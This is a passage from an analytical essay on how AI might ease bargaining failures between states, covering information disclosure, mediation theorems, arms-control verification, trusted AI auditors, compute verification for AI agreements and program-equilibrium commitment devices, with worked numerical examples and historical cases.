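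This is the unravelling argument, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, note that it can fail when proof takes a lot of money or effort, or when A isn't sure that B can provide it, because B then has an innocent excuse for saying nothing. AI could help with both problems. If proof took little money or effort and everybody knew it, B would lose that excuse.

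But unravelling also requires that a tough B gain something by proving it is tough. In the opening example it gains nothing, since it gets 0.35 whether it proves this or fights. A could promise a slightly better share, say 0.36, to any B that proved it was tough, but once A had seen the proof, it would be tempted to demand the full 0.65.

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses a family of games in which the party that learns the truth may use it to take as much as it can. The party with the secret can end up worse off than if it had no way of proving anything. This can happen in the opening example if A again thinks there is only a 30% chance that B is weak. Without proof, A demands 0.65 and both types of B get 0.35. Once proof is possible, A may assume that a silent B is weak. A tough B then proves its type and still gets 0.35, while a weak B drops to 0.1. A may instead read nothing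 into silence and still demand 0.65, in which case neither type has any reason to prove what it is. Both outcomes are consistent with rational behaviour, so the effect of a new way of proving things is hard to predict.

An AI adviser can do the same damage even if it has its client's interests at heart and never makes a mistake. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give an example in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak and an attacker doesn't know which. The payoffs (the defender's first, then the attacker's) are these:

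| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Major attack** | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| **Minor attack** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **No attack** | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker can expect 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from none. It chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2. Suppose the defender has an AI that can publicly prove how strong the defender is. If the defender is strong, the AI will prove it, because the attacker will then stay away. If the AI offers no proof, the attacker can therefore conclude that the defender is weak, and it launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 half the time and −10 the other half, for an average of −3.5.

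The defender is harmed because the AI can't commit to silence. If the AI could bind itself in advance never to reveal anything, the defender would get 2 again. Telling only the defender can also leave it worse off. In another example from Mattsson and colleagues, the AI informs the defender in private, but the attacker knows this, expects the defender to act on the information and changes its own move. The defender then gets 2, when it would have got 3 without any advice. They built these games to show that such harm is possible, so the games can't be used to estimate how common it would be.

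Proving one thing can also expose unrelated secrets. Di Giovanni and Clifton adapt an example in which B's army may be strong or weak and B also has a vulnerable site in one of two places. Suppose that if A raids the right place, A gains 0.2 and B loses 0.2, but if A raids the wrong place, A loses 0.3. A won't raid on a guess, because it would lose 0.05 on average. But any inspectors who came to assess B's army would also find the site. If proving its strength would improve B's share by only 0.1, a strong B will keep the inspectors out. If A thinks B is probably weak, it will then demand more than a strong B will accept, and there will be a war. A government that expects travel bans if it reports a new disease has a similar reason to keep quiet.

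If B could reveal its strength without revealing the site, the unravelling argument would work again, as Clifton points out. But the two may be hard to separate, as they were for Japan in its dispute with Russia in 1904.

### Sharing secrets on conditions

The inspectable copies that Clifton proposes might get around this if they inspected each other and sent back only what the two sides needed to reach a bargain. Di Giovanni and Clifton analyse a more general version of this idea. Each side hands its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other side's device before acting. If A's device is the one they agreed on, B's device might reveal everything and carry out the agreed deal. Otherwise, it would reveal nothing to A and hold A to the lowest payoff possible. A's device would follow the same rule towards B, and the deal it carries out would bar A from raiding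 the vulnerable site.

Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any achievable outcome in which each side does at least as well as it could if the other tried to minimize its payoff. In the opening example, a tough B could get 0.36 and a weak B 0.12. A would then get 0.64 or 0.88, an average of 0.76. Everyone would do better than when A makes its risky demand. If B only had to state its type, this deal would fail, because a weak B would say it was tough and collect 0.36. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges therefore had to exclude deals that reward lying. They can include these deals because the devices disclose B's true type.

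Di Giovanni and Clifton offer the theorem as an upper limit on what very transparent agents could achieve, and no system could do this when they wrote. The simplest devices also cooperate only with the exact devices they are built to recognize, so a harmless difference in design could end the deal. Di Giovanni and Clifton describe programs meant to avoid this weakness. A bigger limitation is that the devices have to bind their owners. B can safely show A its vulnerable site only because A can't go back on its promise, so AI can solve the problem of hidden information this way only if it can also make promises binding.

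Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, propose relying less on promises and more on agents that forget, since an agent can't misuse a secret it has forgotten. In their example, each country sends a general to inspect the other's weapons, and the two generals negotiate based on what they saw and then forget the details. People can't forget on command, but an AI agent might be able to if it ran inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Outsiders can check which program is running there, and that program can be written to delete everything except the final terms. A's agent would return with a deal but no memory of where B's vulnerable site was, so A would again have to guess the location, and a raid wouldn't be worthwhile.

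This seems more practical than building devices that control a whole government, but Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that attackers have extracted secrets from such hardware by measuring its timing or watching how it uses memory. B would be relying on it to hide the location of its most vulnerable site from an enemy with an intelligence service. A would have to accept terms based on evidence it could never review, and B might have staged what the agent saw. The terms could also reveal B's secret, because if B traded away a great deal to keep one island, A might guess that something important was there.

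Forgetting can also benefit the party that forgets. Schlegel and Sun describe a shopkeeper who sees the same customer on two days and knows only that the customer values the product at somewhere between 0 and 1. A shopkeeper who remembers the first day charges 0.3 that day, then 0.6 on the second if the customer bought. Customers expect this, so only those who value the product at 0.6 or more buy on the first day, and the shopkeeper earns an average of 0.45 over the two days. A shopkeeper who is certain to forget can charge 0.5 on both days and earn an average of 0.5. States have a similar problem, because a rival that wins a concession in one crisis learns that it can demand more in the next. A government might concede more readily if its rival were sure to forget. But most concessions between states are public, so the rival government would still know about them after its AI's memory was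 deleted.

### What a go-between can do

Several proposals for AI diplomacy rely on a neutral mediator that hears each side in confidence. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a limit on what any such mediator can achieve. In their model, a seller and a buyer each know privately what an object is worth to them, and neither can be sure that the buyer values it more. Either can walk away, and nobody adds money from outside. Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee that they trade whenever the object is worth more to the buyer.

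In the standard case, each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the two values are independent. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be 1/6. The best procedure possible produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Write d for the difference between the two values. The average gain is then

∫ d(1 − d) dd, taken from d = 1/4 to d = 1, which equals 9/64.

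That is about 16% less than 1/6. The share of worthwhile trades that fail is much larger, at 44%, but those trades would have produced the smallest gains.

These losses come from the need to keep both parties honest. A mediator could do this by charging the buyer the seller's value and paying the seller the buyer's value, because neither could then improve its price by lying. But the mediator would have to cover the difference on every trade, which would cost as much as the trade was worth. Without that subsidy, the mediator can discourage exaggeration only by letting some good deals fail. A more intelligent mediator would face the same limit, because better calculation doesn't change what the parties are willing to reveal.

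People disagree about how much this matters in practice. In a post on coordination tools, Forethought conceded that parties would sometimes do best to mislead an AI mediator, but hoped for a design in which this was rarely true. A reader replied that since some loss is unavoidable, it might be better to make honesty the best policy and accept the loss, unless something like mind-reading technology changed the assumptions. A co-author of the post answered that real negotiators aren't perfectly rational and may not be able to find a lie that benefits them. The co-author also hoped that reputation, repeated dealings and bargaining over more issues would help, and mentioned claims that the losses are small in practice. The reader skimmed a paper on the subject and objected that it allowed each side only a few possible values, whereas real bargainers may have many.

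The appeal to imperfect rationality is the weakest of these replies, because a government might want its AI negotiator to find profitable lies. Bargaining over many issues is more promising, since a party that claims to care intensely about all of them is easy to disbelieve. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) describes another solution, for parties that don't yet know what a settlement is worth to them. A mediator meets each side in private, gradually helps it discover what a settlement is worth to it, and proposes terms along the way. This always leads to an efficient settlement. An AI could do this for a government that was unsure of its own interests, but it wouldn't help with one that already knew what it was hiding.

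The theorem doesn't explain the war in the opening example. A and B both know that A has a 0.6 chance of winning, so they know that giving A a share of 0.6 is better for both than war, whatever B's costs. A passes up that deal because its risky demand is worth 0.70 on average. To prevent the war, a mediator that can't impose terms has to change what A believes about B.

Fey and Ramsay prove that when rivals hide their cost of fighting, a mediator can't get them to reveal it if it knows only what they tell it. Suppose the mediator passes on what state B says to state A. If A believes the mediator, B will lie to the mediator when its cost of fighting is high, just as it would lie to A. If A doesn't believe the mediator, B can safely be honest, but A learns nothing. The proof covers mediators with any bias and any number of private meetings, as long as both states remain free to fight. So an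 AI that only carried messages about the cost of fighting could achieve no more than the two governments could by talking to each other.

The evidence on human mediators partly supports this. Fey and Ramsay cite work by Burcu Savun, who estimated that mediators with good independent information had a 39.7% chance of success, compared with 1.4% for those with none. But Savun measured information by a mediator's embassies, trade and alliances with the parties, which also give it influence over them. Fey and Ramsay also cite an experiment in which 212 students played out a border dispute between Ecuador and Peru. Mediators who could offer rewards and punishments improved the players' results, but those who could only pass messages did not. Pairs with a mediator who could only pass messages still reached agreement more often than pairs with no mediator, which the theorem doesn't predict.

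### Whom the parties would believe

A mediator with its own information can help only if it is believed. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that A won't believe what it hears about B's resolve from a mediator who favours B, or even from one who only wants peace. Suppose a mediator who only wants peace is 80% sure B is weak. If it tells A this, A will demand 0.9 and there will be a 20% chance of war. If it says B is tough, A will demand 0.65 and there will be no war. The mediator will therefore say B is tough whatever it thinks, and A will ignore it. A mediator who also wants A to do well is more credible, because it has a reason to tell A when B would back down.

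Kydd illustrates this with two warnings. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, had an envoy tell Argentina's leader that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and the Argentine leader didn't believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin warned Slobodan Milosevic, the Serbian president of Yugoslavia, that NATO might invade. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms, which Kydd attributes to Russia's known sympathy for Serbia. But NATO had already been bombing Serbia for more than two months, and Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which Russia no longer sided with Milosevic and the threat of invasion mattered little.

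An AI mediator trained only to prevent war would have the same credibility problem as Kydd's peacemaker. But if both sides could inspect it and confirm that it would report its honest estimate whatever the consequences, it wouldn't need to be biased. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that mediators from democracies are more credible because a free press is more likely to catch them lying. Regular public audits might make an AI more credible in a similar way, without requiring both sides to confirm its honesty themselves.

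### When the secret is military strength

A mediator without its own information has better prospects when the hidden fact is who would win. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) shows that a mediator who keeps confidences can then do as well as an arbitrator who can enforce a settlement. The result differs from Fey and Ramsay's because B's cost of fighting affects only B's payoff from war, while B's strength also affects A's payoff.

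A numerical example shows how this works. Two states dispute a prize worth 1, and war would destroy 0.3 of it. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong state takes the remaining 0.7 from a weak one, and states of equal strength get 0.35 each. A strong state that knows nothing about its opponent expects 0.525 from war, so it will refuse an equal split. The mediator asks each state about its strength in private and then follows a rule that both of them know:

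- If both say they are weak, it proposes an equal split.
- If only one says it is strong, it proposes 0.7 for that state with probability 5/8, and an equal split otherwise.
- If both say they are strong, it proposes an equal split half the time. The other half, it quits and they fight.

If everyone is honest, a strong state that is offered an equal split can't tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. There is a 3/7 chance that the opponent is weak, so war is worth 3/7 × 0.7 + 4/7 × 0.35 = 0.5, and the state has no reason to refuse. A weak state expects 0.4375 whether it tells the truth or lies, so it has no reason to lie. War happens only when both states are strong and the mediator quits, which happens 12.5% of the time. If the mediator always revealed who was weak, it would have to quit more often to keep weak states honest, and the risk of war would be at least 20%.

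The mediator has to be willing to walk away from two strong states even when it could still offer them a deal both would accept. Hörner and colleagues warn that without this commitment, mediation may be no better than direct talks. A human diplomat would find it hard to let a war start in order to keep states honest in other disputes. A program could keep the commitment more reliably, but governments would have to agree in advance to use a mediator that will sometimes abandon them on purpose.

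Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested this kind of mediation on people, with a computer as the mediator. The participants, who knew the rule the computer followed, were more honest with it than with each other, but they reached peace no more often. Part of the explanation is that the best rule leaves no margin for error. In the example above, a strong state is exactly indifferent between an equal split and war. If even a few weak states pretend to be strong, a strong state will do better by refusing the equal split and fighting, because some of its apparently strong opponents will really be weak. Casella and colleagues found that the participants' mistakes did each of them little harm but led to many more conflicts.

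A mediator could allow for some mistakes by offering mismatched states an equal split less often, but it would then have to quit more often. In the example, it could give both kinds of state a small incentive to follow the rule if it accepted a 17% risk of war instead of 12.5%. AI negotiators might also follow the rule more exactly than people do, but each government would still need to be confident that the other side's AI was telling the mediator the truth.

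## Can AI check compliance without exposing secrets

A promise that nobody can enforce may still hold if the other side would quickly notice a breach and respond. If B promised not to build banned weapons, it could let inspectors in to check. They could count B's missiles, even though they couldn't verify its resolve. Yet states rarely agree to limit their arms, and in 2016 they spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces, or 2.2% of world output.

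*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that states refuse inspections because inspectors learn too much. A visit that shows a base has no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. An AI auditor that reported only whether the inspected state was complying might solve this problem, if both sides could trust it.

### How much checking a deal needs

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B can secretly build new weapons, and state A wants to prevent this. In each round, A either offers B a settlement or takes a costly step against it, such as attacking or building more weapons of its own. B decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer, and whether to try to arm. If B succeeds in arming, A finds out, because B wants to use its new strength to bargain. If the attempt fails, A may not notice it. Without a deal, B tries to arm whenever it can, and A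 may respond with an arms race or a war.

Suppose an arms race would leave A with 0.5 and B with 0.3 out of a total of 1, wasting the other 0.2. Under a deal not to arm, A could offer B up to the whole 0.2 as a reward for complying. Cheating would cost B 0.02 and give it a 40% chance of getting weapons that raise its payoff to 0.7, compared with 0.3 if A catches it. B's temptation to cheat is therefore 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.3) − 0.02 = 0.14. B loses the reward if it succeeds in arming, and also if it fails and A detects the attempt. If A detects failed attempts with probability q, and neither side discounts the future, B will comply as long as

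0.2 × (0.4 + 0.6q) ≥ 0.14,

which requires q to be at least 0.5. In words, the reward for complying, multiplied by the chance that cheating comes to light, must be at least as large as the temptation to cheat. If A's satellites and spies can detect half of all failed attempts, A and B can make a deal without any inspections.

A needs better monitoring if B could arm faster or would gain more by arming. A ban on nuclear weapons therefore needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred warheads, because a few hidden warheads matter more when none are allowed. False alarms also make a deal harder to sustain, since B has less reason to comply if A may punish it anyway. In the example, if A wrongly accuses a compliant B 10% of the time, A must detect 67% of failed attempts instead of 50%. If it does so more than 30% of the time, the deal fails even if A detects every attempt.

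### When inspectors learn too much

Now suppose A's satellites and spies detect only 30% of failed attempts, so B would have to admit inspectors to raise that to 50%. If the inspectors learned nothing else of military value, B would gladly let them in. Coe and Vaynman prove that some level of inspection would then support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A could respond to B's arming as quickly as without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race in the meantime.

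Inspections usually reveal other things too, and these can make attacking more attractive to A. B can also expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth −0.02 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.44 to B. The deal has to leave B at least that much, so A can get at most 0.56 from it. If the inspectors learn enough to make an attack worth more than 0.56 to A, A will attack instead of keeping the deal.

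Suppose an attack is worth 0.5 to A before any inspections, and each ten-point increase in detection adds 0.04 to its value. B can then safely allow inspections that raise detection to 45%, but A needs at least 50%. No level of inspection satisfies both, so they arm. If each ten-point increase added only 0.01, B could safely allow detection of up to 90%, and any level from 50% to 90% would be acceptable to both. Coe and Vaynman call A's minimum the transparency requirement and B's maximum the security requirement.

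The underlying difficulty is again that A cannot make a binding promise. B would let the inspectors see everything if A could commit not to use what they learned.

A ban on producing uranium or plutonium for bombs is easier to inspect than a ban on turning that material into bombs. Inspectors can check the first by visiting a few large plants that work slowly and contain few other secrets, but they might have to search many military bases to check the second. A country with a free press and privately owned factories also has fewer secrets for inspectors to stumble on than one where the army runs the factories and protects the government from its own people.

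### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq and the United States would both have been better off if Iraq had proved that it had given up its weapons of mass destruction and the United States had left it alone. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. American intelligence could not confirm the suspension from outside. Iraq had hidden much of its earlier work so well that inspectors found it only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

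The inspections that might have shown whether Iraq was hiding weapons also threatened Saddam's life. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors needed access to his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly took his refusals as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

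Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without this trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. The first conclusion is better supported than the second, because a government already trying to overthrow Saddam might have continued even after learning that he had no weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. The naval treaties of Washington and London therefore needed no inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, which only inspectors could have tracked. Britain resisted inspections because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. If inspectors had exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness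 of the cupboard", France might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. This is the most direct evidence for the theory, because the British cabinet spelled out these fears in its papers.

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a weapons freeze in 1964 but later limited similar weapons in the SALT I talks. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which had by then made it possible to count missile silos. The mobile missiles covered by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty were harder to see. The United States first demanded inspections anytime, anywhere, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Inspectors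 also measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off appeared at some point in each rivalry, but other obstacles may have blocked some of the deals, so the 40% figure doesn't measure how much arming the trade-off caused. In a later book, Vaynman (2026) argues that changes of leadership and social unrest can also make arms control possible.

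Vaynman and Volpe (2023) extend the theory to 24 military technologies in *Dual Use Deception*. They expect arms control to have the worst prospects where outsiders can't easily tell military from civilian use and where armies and businesses use the technology for many purposes. Satellites became such a technology in the 1970s. A spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage it, and inspecting one might expose secrets about many other systems, so the superpowers never agreed to ban anti-satellite weapons. Military and civilian nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few other uses, so states could accept inspectors without exposing the rest of their armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face the same problems as those to control satellites.

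### An auditor that reports only the answer

AI might help A see more without entering B's territory. Satellites made it possible to monitor missile silos from space, and software that reads satellite images faster could do the same for other weapons. But B could not control what else A found, including targets to attack.

A third party could also see everything and report only whether B is complying. Coe and Vaynman note that this would remove the trade-off in principle. In practice, A may fear that the third party will overlook cheating, and B may fear that A's spies will infiltrate it, as American spies reportedly did with the United Nations inspectors in Iraq. Forethought's proposal for confidential monitoring would give this job to an AI.

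*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a system could work. In its simplest example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much they have. They agree on an AI model, the exact question to ask it, the format of the inputs, and the two permitted answers, "first" and "second". The model reads both figures in a sealed environment, gives one of the two answers, and keeps no memory of what it read. A model could audit a missile factory in the same way, examining production records and camera footage and answering only "compliant", "not compliant" or "unclear".

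For this to work, both sides would have to trust several things:

- **The hardware.** The machine must not leak what it reads, and it must erase everything afterwards. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a chip that the parties X-ray and compare with its blueprints, then run inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The Nvidia chips they discuss could not by themselves guarantee that data in memory stayed secret or that nothing remained afterwards, so operators would have to isolate them and switch them off between uses.
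- **The training.** The model must be good enough to judge the evidence, and neither side can have trained it to favour one answer. Publishing the model would not settle this, because inspecting its weights does not by itself show what it will do.
- **The questions.** Even short answers give something away. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of possibilities, so twenty well-chosen questions could pick out one site among a million. The parties therefore have to limit how many questions A can ask as well as what they are about.
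- **The evidence.** As with Schlegel and Sun's forgetful negotiators, B might stage what the auditor sees, so somebody has to make sure that the cameras and sensors are recording the real factory.

Cryptography can replace some of this trust with mathematics. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose B wants to convince a colour-blind A that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. A hides the balls behind its back, decides at random whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks B whether they were swapped. B can always tell if the colours differ but can only guess if they are the same, and the chance of guessing right ten times in a row is less than one in a thousand. After ten correct answers, A can be confident that the colours differ without learning what they are.

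Such proofs work best when the claim is a precise calculation, such as whether a total is below a limit. They are much less practical for questions such as whether a laboratory's notes suggest weapons research, and those are the questions for which an AI model would be most useful. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that a model would give weaker guarantees, because nobody can prove mathematically that it has understood a vaguely worded question correctly.

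### How much of this exists

The most detailed work on AI verification concerns agreements about AI itself, such as limits on training very large models. Verification could start with the computers. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that advanced AI needs so much computing power that outsiders can detect it. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the known data centres are being used as their owners declare, and that there are no secret ones.

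*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance without exposing secrets. The table summarises how each would work and how close it is to being usable.

| Method | How it would work | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of their activity for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but not secure enough against a determined state |
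| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Could be added to existing chips after more research |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors check that the declared work accounts for the computing power used | Could be added to existing chips after more research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready to use, but effectiveness is uncertain |
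| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Has precedents, but effectiveness is uncertain |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and surveillance | Already in use, but effectiveness is uncertain |

The methods closest to ready are the old ones, which rely on people. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but many of the devices those answers require do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

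*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) likewise concludes that most of the methods it examines need years of research. Scher and Thiergart are still hopeful because physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. For example, an inspector can count chips today. But inspections require more access, which Coe and Vaynman's states refuse to give, so they work best where the trade-off between transparency and security is already mild. Scher and Thiergart also discuss using an AI that both sides trust to test each other's models without revealing them, but say that this depends on favourable progress in AI.

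Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that early investment in verification could make later agreements cheaper and safer. Some of the methods needed have since advanced. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a checker who knows the relevant details of the original set-up can rerun a declared AI computation and get exactly the same result. Enforcement of limits on training currently relies on developers' own reports, but Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that developers could prove facts about their training runs without revealing how they trained the model.

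Rivals may not need to agree on a chip that they both trust. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres. It would repeat calculations, cross-check the results and keep the equipment under physical guard, so both sides would only have to trust simple components that they could inspect. This would help with the hardware problem, but repeating a calculation only confirms that the computer ran the agreed program, not that the program checks for the right thing.

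Checking what an AI system will do is harder than checking how much computing went into it. INF Treaty inspectors could measure a physical signal, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no comparable measurement can yet show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. A limit on the size of training runs is therefore easier to check than a ban on dangerous behaviour, even if the behaviour is what worries the signatories.

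### Better analysis also finds more secrets

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) expects new tools to make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) replies that better analysis can also extract more secrets from the same data. He considers a possible US-China agreement to declare large AI training runs in advance. Even brief reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, especially if an analyst combines the reports with satellite images, hiring records and research papers. A government would also have to worry about what future AI systems might find in data its rival had stored.

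With the earlier numbers, this could destroy a deal. Suppose inspections let A detect 70% of failed attempts to arm and make an attack worth 0.54 to A. Both sides can accept that. A then acquires an AI system that detects 90% from the same data, but also reveals enough about B's defences to make an attack worth 0.57. That is above the limit of 0.56, so the deal fails, even though A has become better at detecting cheating.

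B could respond by handing over less data. Whether that saves the deal depends on how many secrets A learns for each violation it can detect, and AI could raise or lower this ratio. Daley fears a loop in which B restricts access, A becomes less certain and demands more, and B becomes more afraid of spying. An AI auditor that kept the raw data sealed could slow this loop, because A's analysts would see much less. Daley wants inspected states to be able to check what the auditor collected, kept and disclosed. He cites a study that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but warns that this doesn't show the method would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state.

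### Who decides what is good enough

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two countries disagreed on other matters too, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

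Daley uses this dispute to argue that science alone can't determine how much verification is adequate. Seismologists could estimate how many tests might go undetected, but governments had to decide how many they could tolerate. Opponents of a ban could treat any remaining doubt as a reason to reject it, while supporters could argue that a cheat would risk getting caught.

AI could reduce doubt about compliance. If instruments had been able to identify every underground explosion from abroad, the argument over whether to allow three or seven inspection visits would have mattered much less. But some doubt usually remains. If an AI auditor reported a 5% chance of a violation, each government would still have to decide whether that was acceptable, and politicians who opposed the treaty could always insist on a stricter limit, such as 1%.

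Daley suggests that rivals test verification systems together before they negotiate, so that they at least agree on what the systems can detect and what information they leak. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear test monitoring, but it took two decades. AI developers may change their methods many times in that period, and a limit on the size of training runs becomes less useful if smaller runs can produce equally powerful models. The checks also have to work during training, because A cannot prevent a breach if it finds proof only after B has trained and copied a banned model.

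## Can AI make promises binding

Catching a breach helps only if somebody can respond in time. Parties can also arrange things beforehand so that breaking a promise is impossible or gains them nothing. People do this without a government by handing a decision to someone or something they can't easily overrule. For example, a seller can tell an agent never to accept less than a certain price and then leave town. A promise can also depend on what others do, as when a shop advertises that it will match any competitor's price. Software suits these conditional promises because the promise can be written as a program that also carries it out, and the other side can read the program beforehand.

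### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed how such programs could get two players to cooperate even if they met only once. In the earlier example, two countries decide whether to pay for disease-surveillance stations. Each gets 1 if both pay and 0 if neither does, but a country that lets the other pay alone gets 2.

Now suppose that each country submits a computer program, which reads the other country's program and then decides whether to pay. A submits this one:

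*If the other program is identical to this one, pay. Otherwise, do not pay.*

If B submits the same program, the texts match, so both countries pay and each gets 1. If B submits anything else, A's program doesn't pay, and B gets at most 0. So B has no reason to switch to another program, and neither does A. This requires no later punishment, and the countries don't have to meet again. B can't exploit A's promise, because A has promised to pay only if B has made the same promise.

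Each program should respond to the other program's text rather than to what the other country does, because rules that depend on each other's results can be impossible to satisfy together. For example, if two shops each advertise a price $50 below the other's, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. Comparing the texts of two programs, however, always gives a definite answer. This doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because if both countries submit programs that never pay, neither can gain by changing its own.

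*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves a much more general result, which Clifton uses in listing the causes of coordination failure. It covers any game in which two players have a finite number of options and can each choose whether to use a device that responds to the other's, as the programs do. With the right set of devices to choose from, the players can reach any possible outcome that gives each at least as much as it could get if the other tried to hold it down. Patient players could reach the same outcomes by playing repeatedly and punishing cheats. The gunslingers in Fearon's example can't threaten later punishment, but they could each send a device.

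The outcomes include lotteries, which help when only one side can have the prize. Suppose each side gets 2 if both fight. If one fights and the other gives way, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing, and if both give way, neither gets anything. A fair draw to decide who gives way gives each side 5 on average. If each side chose at random separately instead, they would sometimes both fight or both give way, and with equal shares they could get at most 3.125 each on average. They can hold the draw without a trusted referee by each secretly picking 1 or 2, with A winning if the numbers match. Either side can make the odds even by picking at random, whatever the other does. Powell objected to lotteries because the loser would still have an army. Here the loser's device has already bound it to give way, provided that the device controls the army.

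### What the theorem takes for granted

Kalai and colleagues studied what was mathematically possible and left open who would build the devices. They assumed that each device can detect exactly what the other is. If B can't see A's device, B may have no reason to respond to it, although economists disagree about whether hidden instructions can still make a difference.

The theorem also assumes that neither side has secrets. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends it to players who do, but only for outcomes that give nobody a reason to lie. Di Giovanni and Clifton avoid that limit with devices that truthfully reveal a player's secrets as well as binding the player to promises. The two sides must also choose compatible devices, which is difficult when many deals are possible and the sides prefer different ones.

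The most demanding assumption is that somebody carries out the moves the devices select. Tennenholtz says that the computer running the programs doesn't need the power to make those moves, and he assumes that the players will make them. If two governments' programs both selected disarmament, someone would still have to dismantle the missiles.

Reading the other side's device is also difficult, because no general method can work out how every possible program will behave. A program could avoid relying on exact copies by cooperating whenever it can prove that the other will cooperate with it, and a theorem in logic shows that two such programs can succeed without circular reasoning. Programs can also simulate each other, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that such programs can't achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random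 numbers.

Modern AI makes the problem worse because its weights are hard to interpret. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, tried to avoid this by having language models write their strategies as ordinary code. Each model read the other's code and improved its own in response. The method worked in several simple coordination games and in a game where agents gather food together on a grid. Agents benefit from cooperating in these games, so the results are little evidence of whether a model could recognize code that an opponent wrote to deceive it.

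An imperfect reader may still be good enough for a small deal. Suppose B submits a program that looks honest but never pays, and A's reader catches such fakes with probability q. B gets 2 if the fake works and 0 if A catches it, compared with 1 for an honest program. Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

2 × (1 − q) ≤ 1,

so A has to catch at least half of the fakes. If deceiving A were worth 10 to B instead of 2, A would have to catch 90% of them. AI systems that can read each other fairly well could therefore support modest agreements long before they could support disarmament.

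### Who could change the enforcer later

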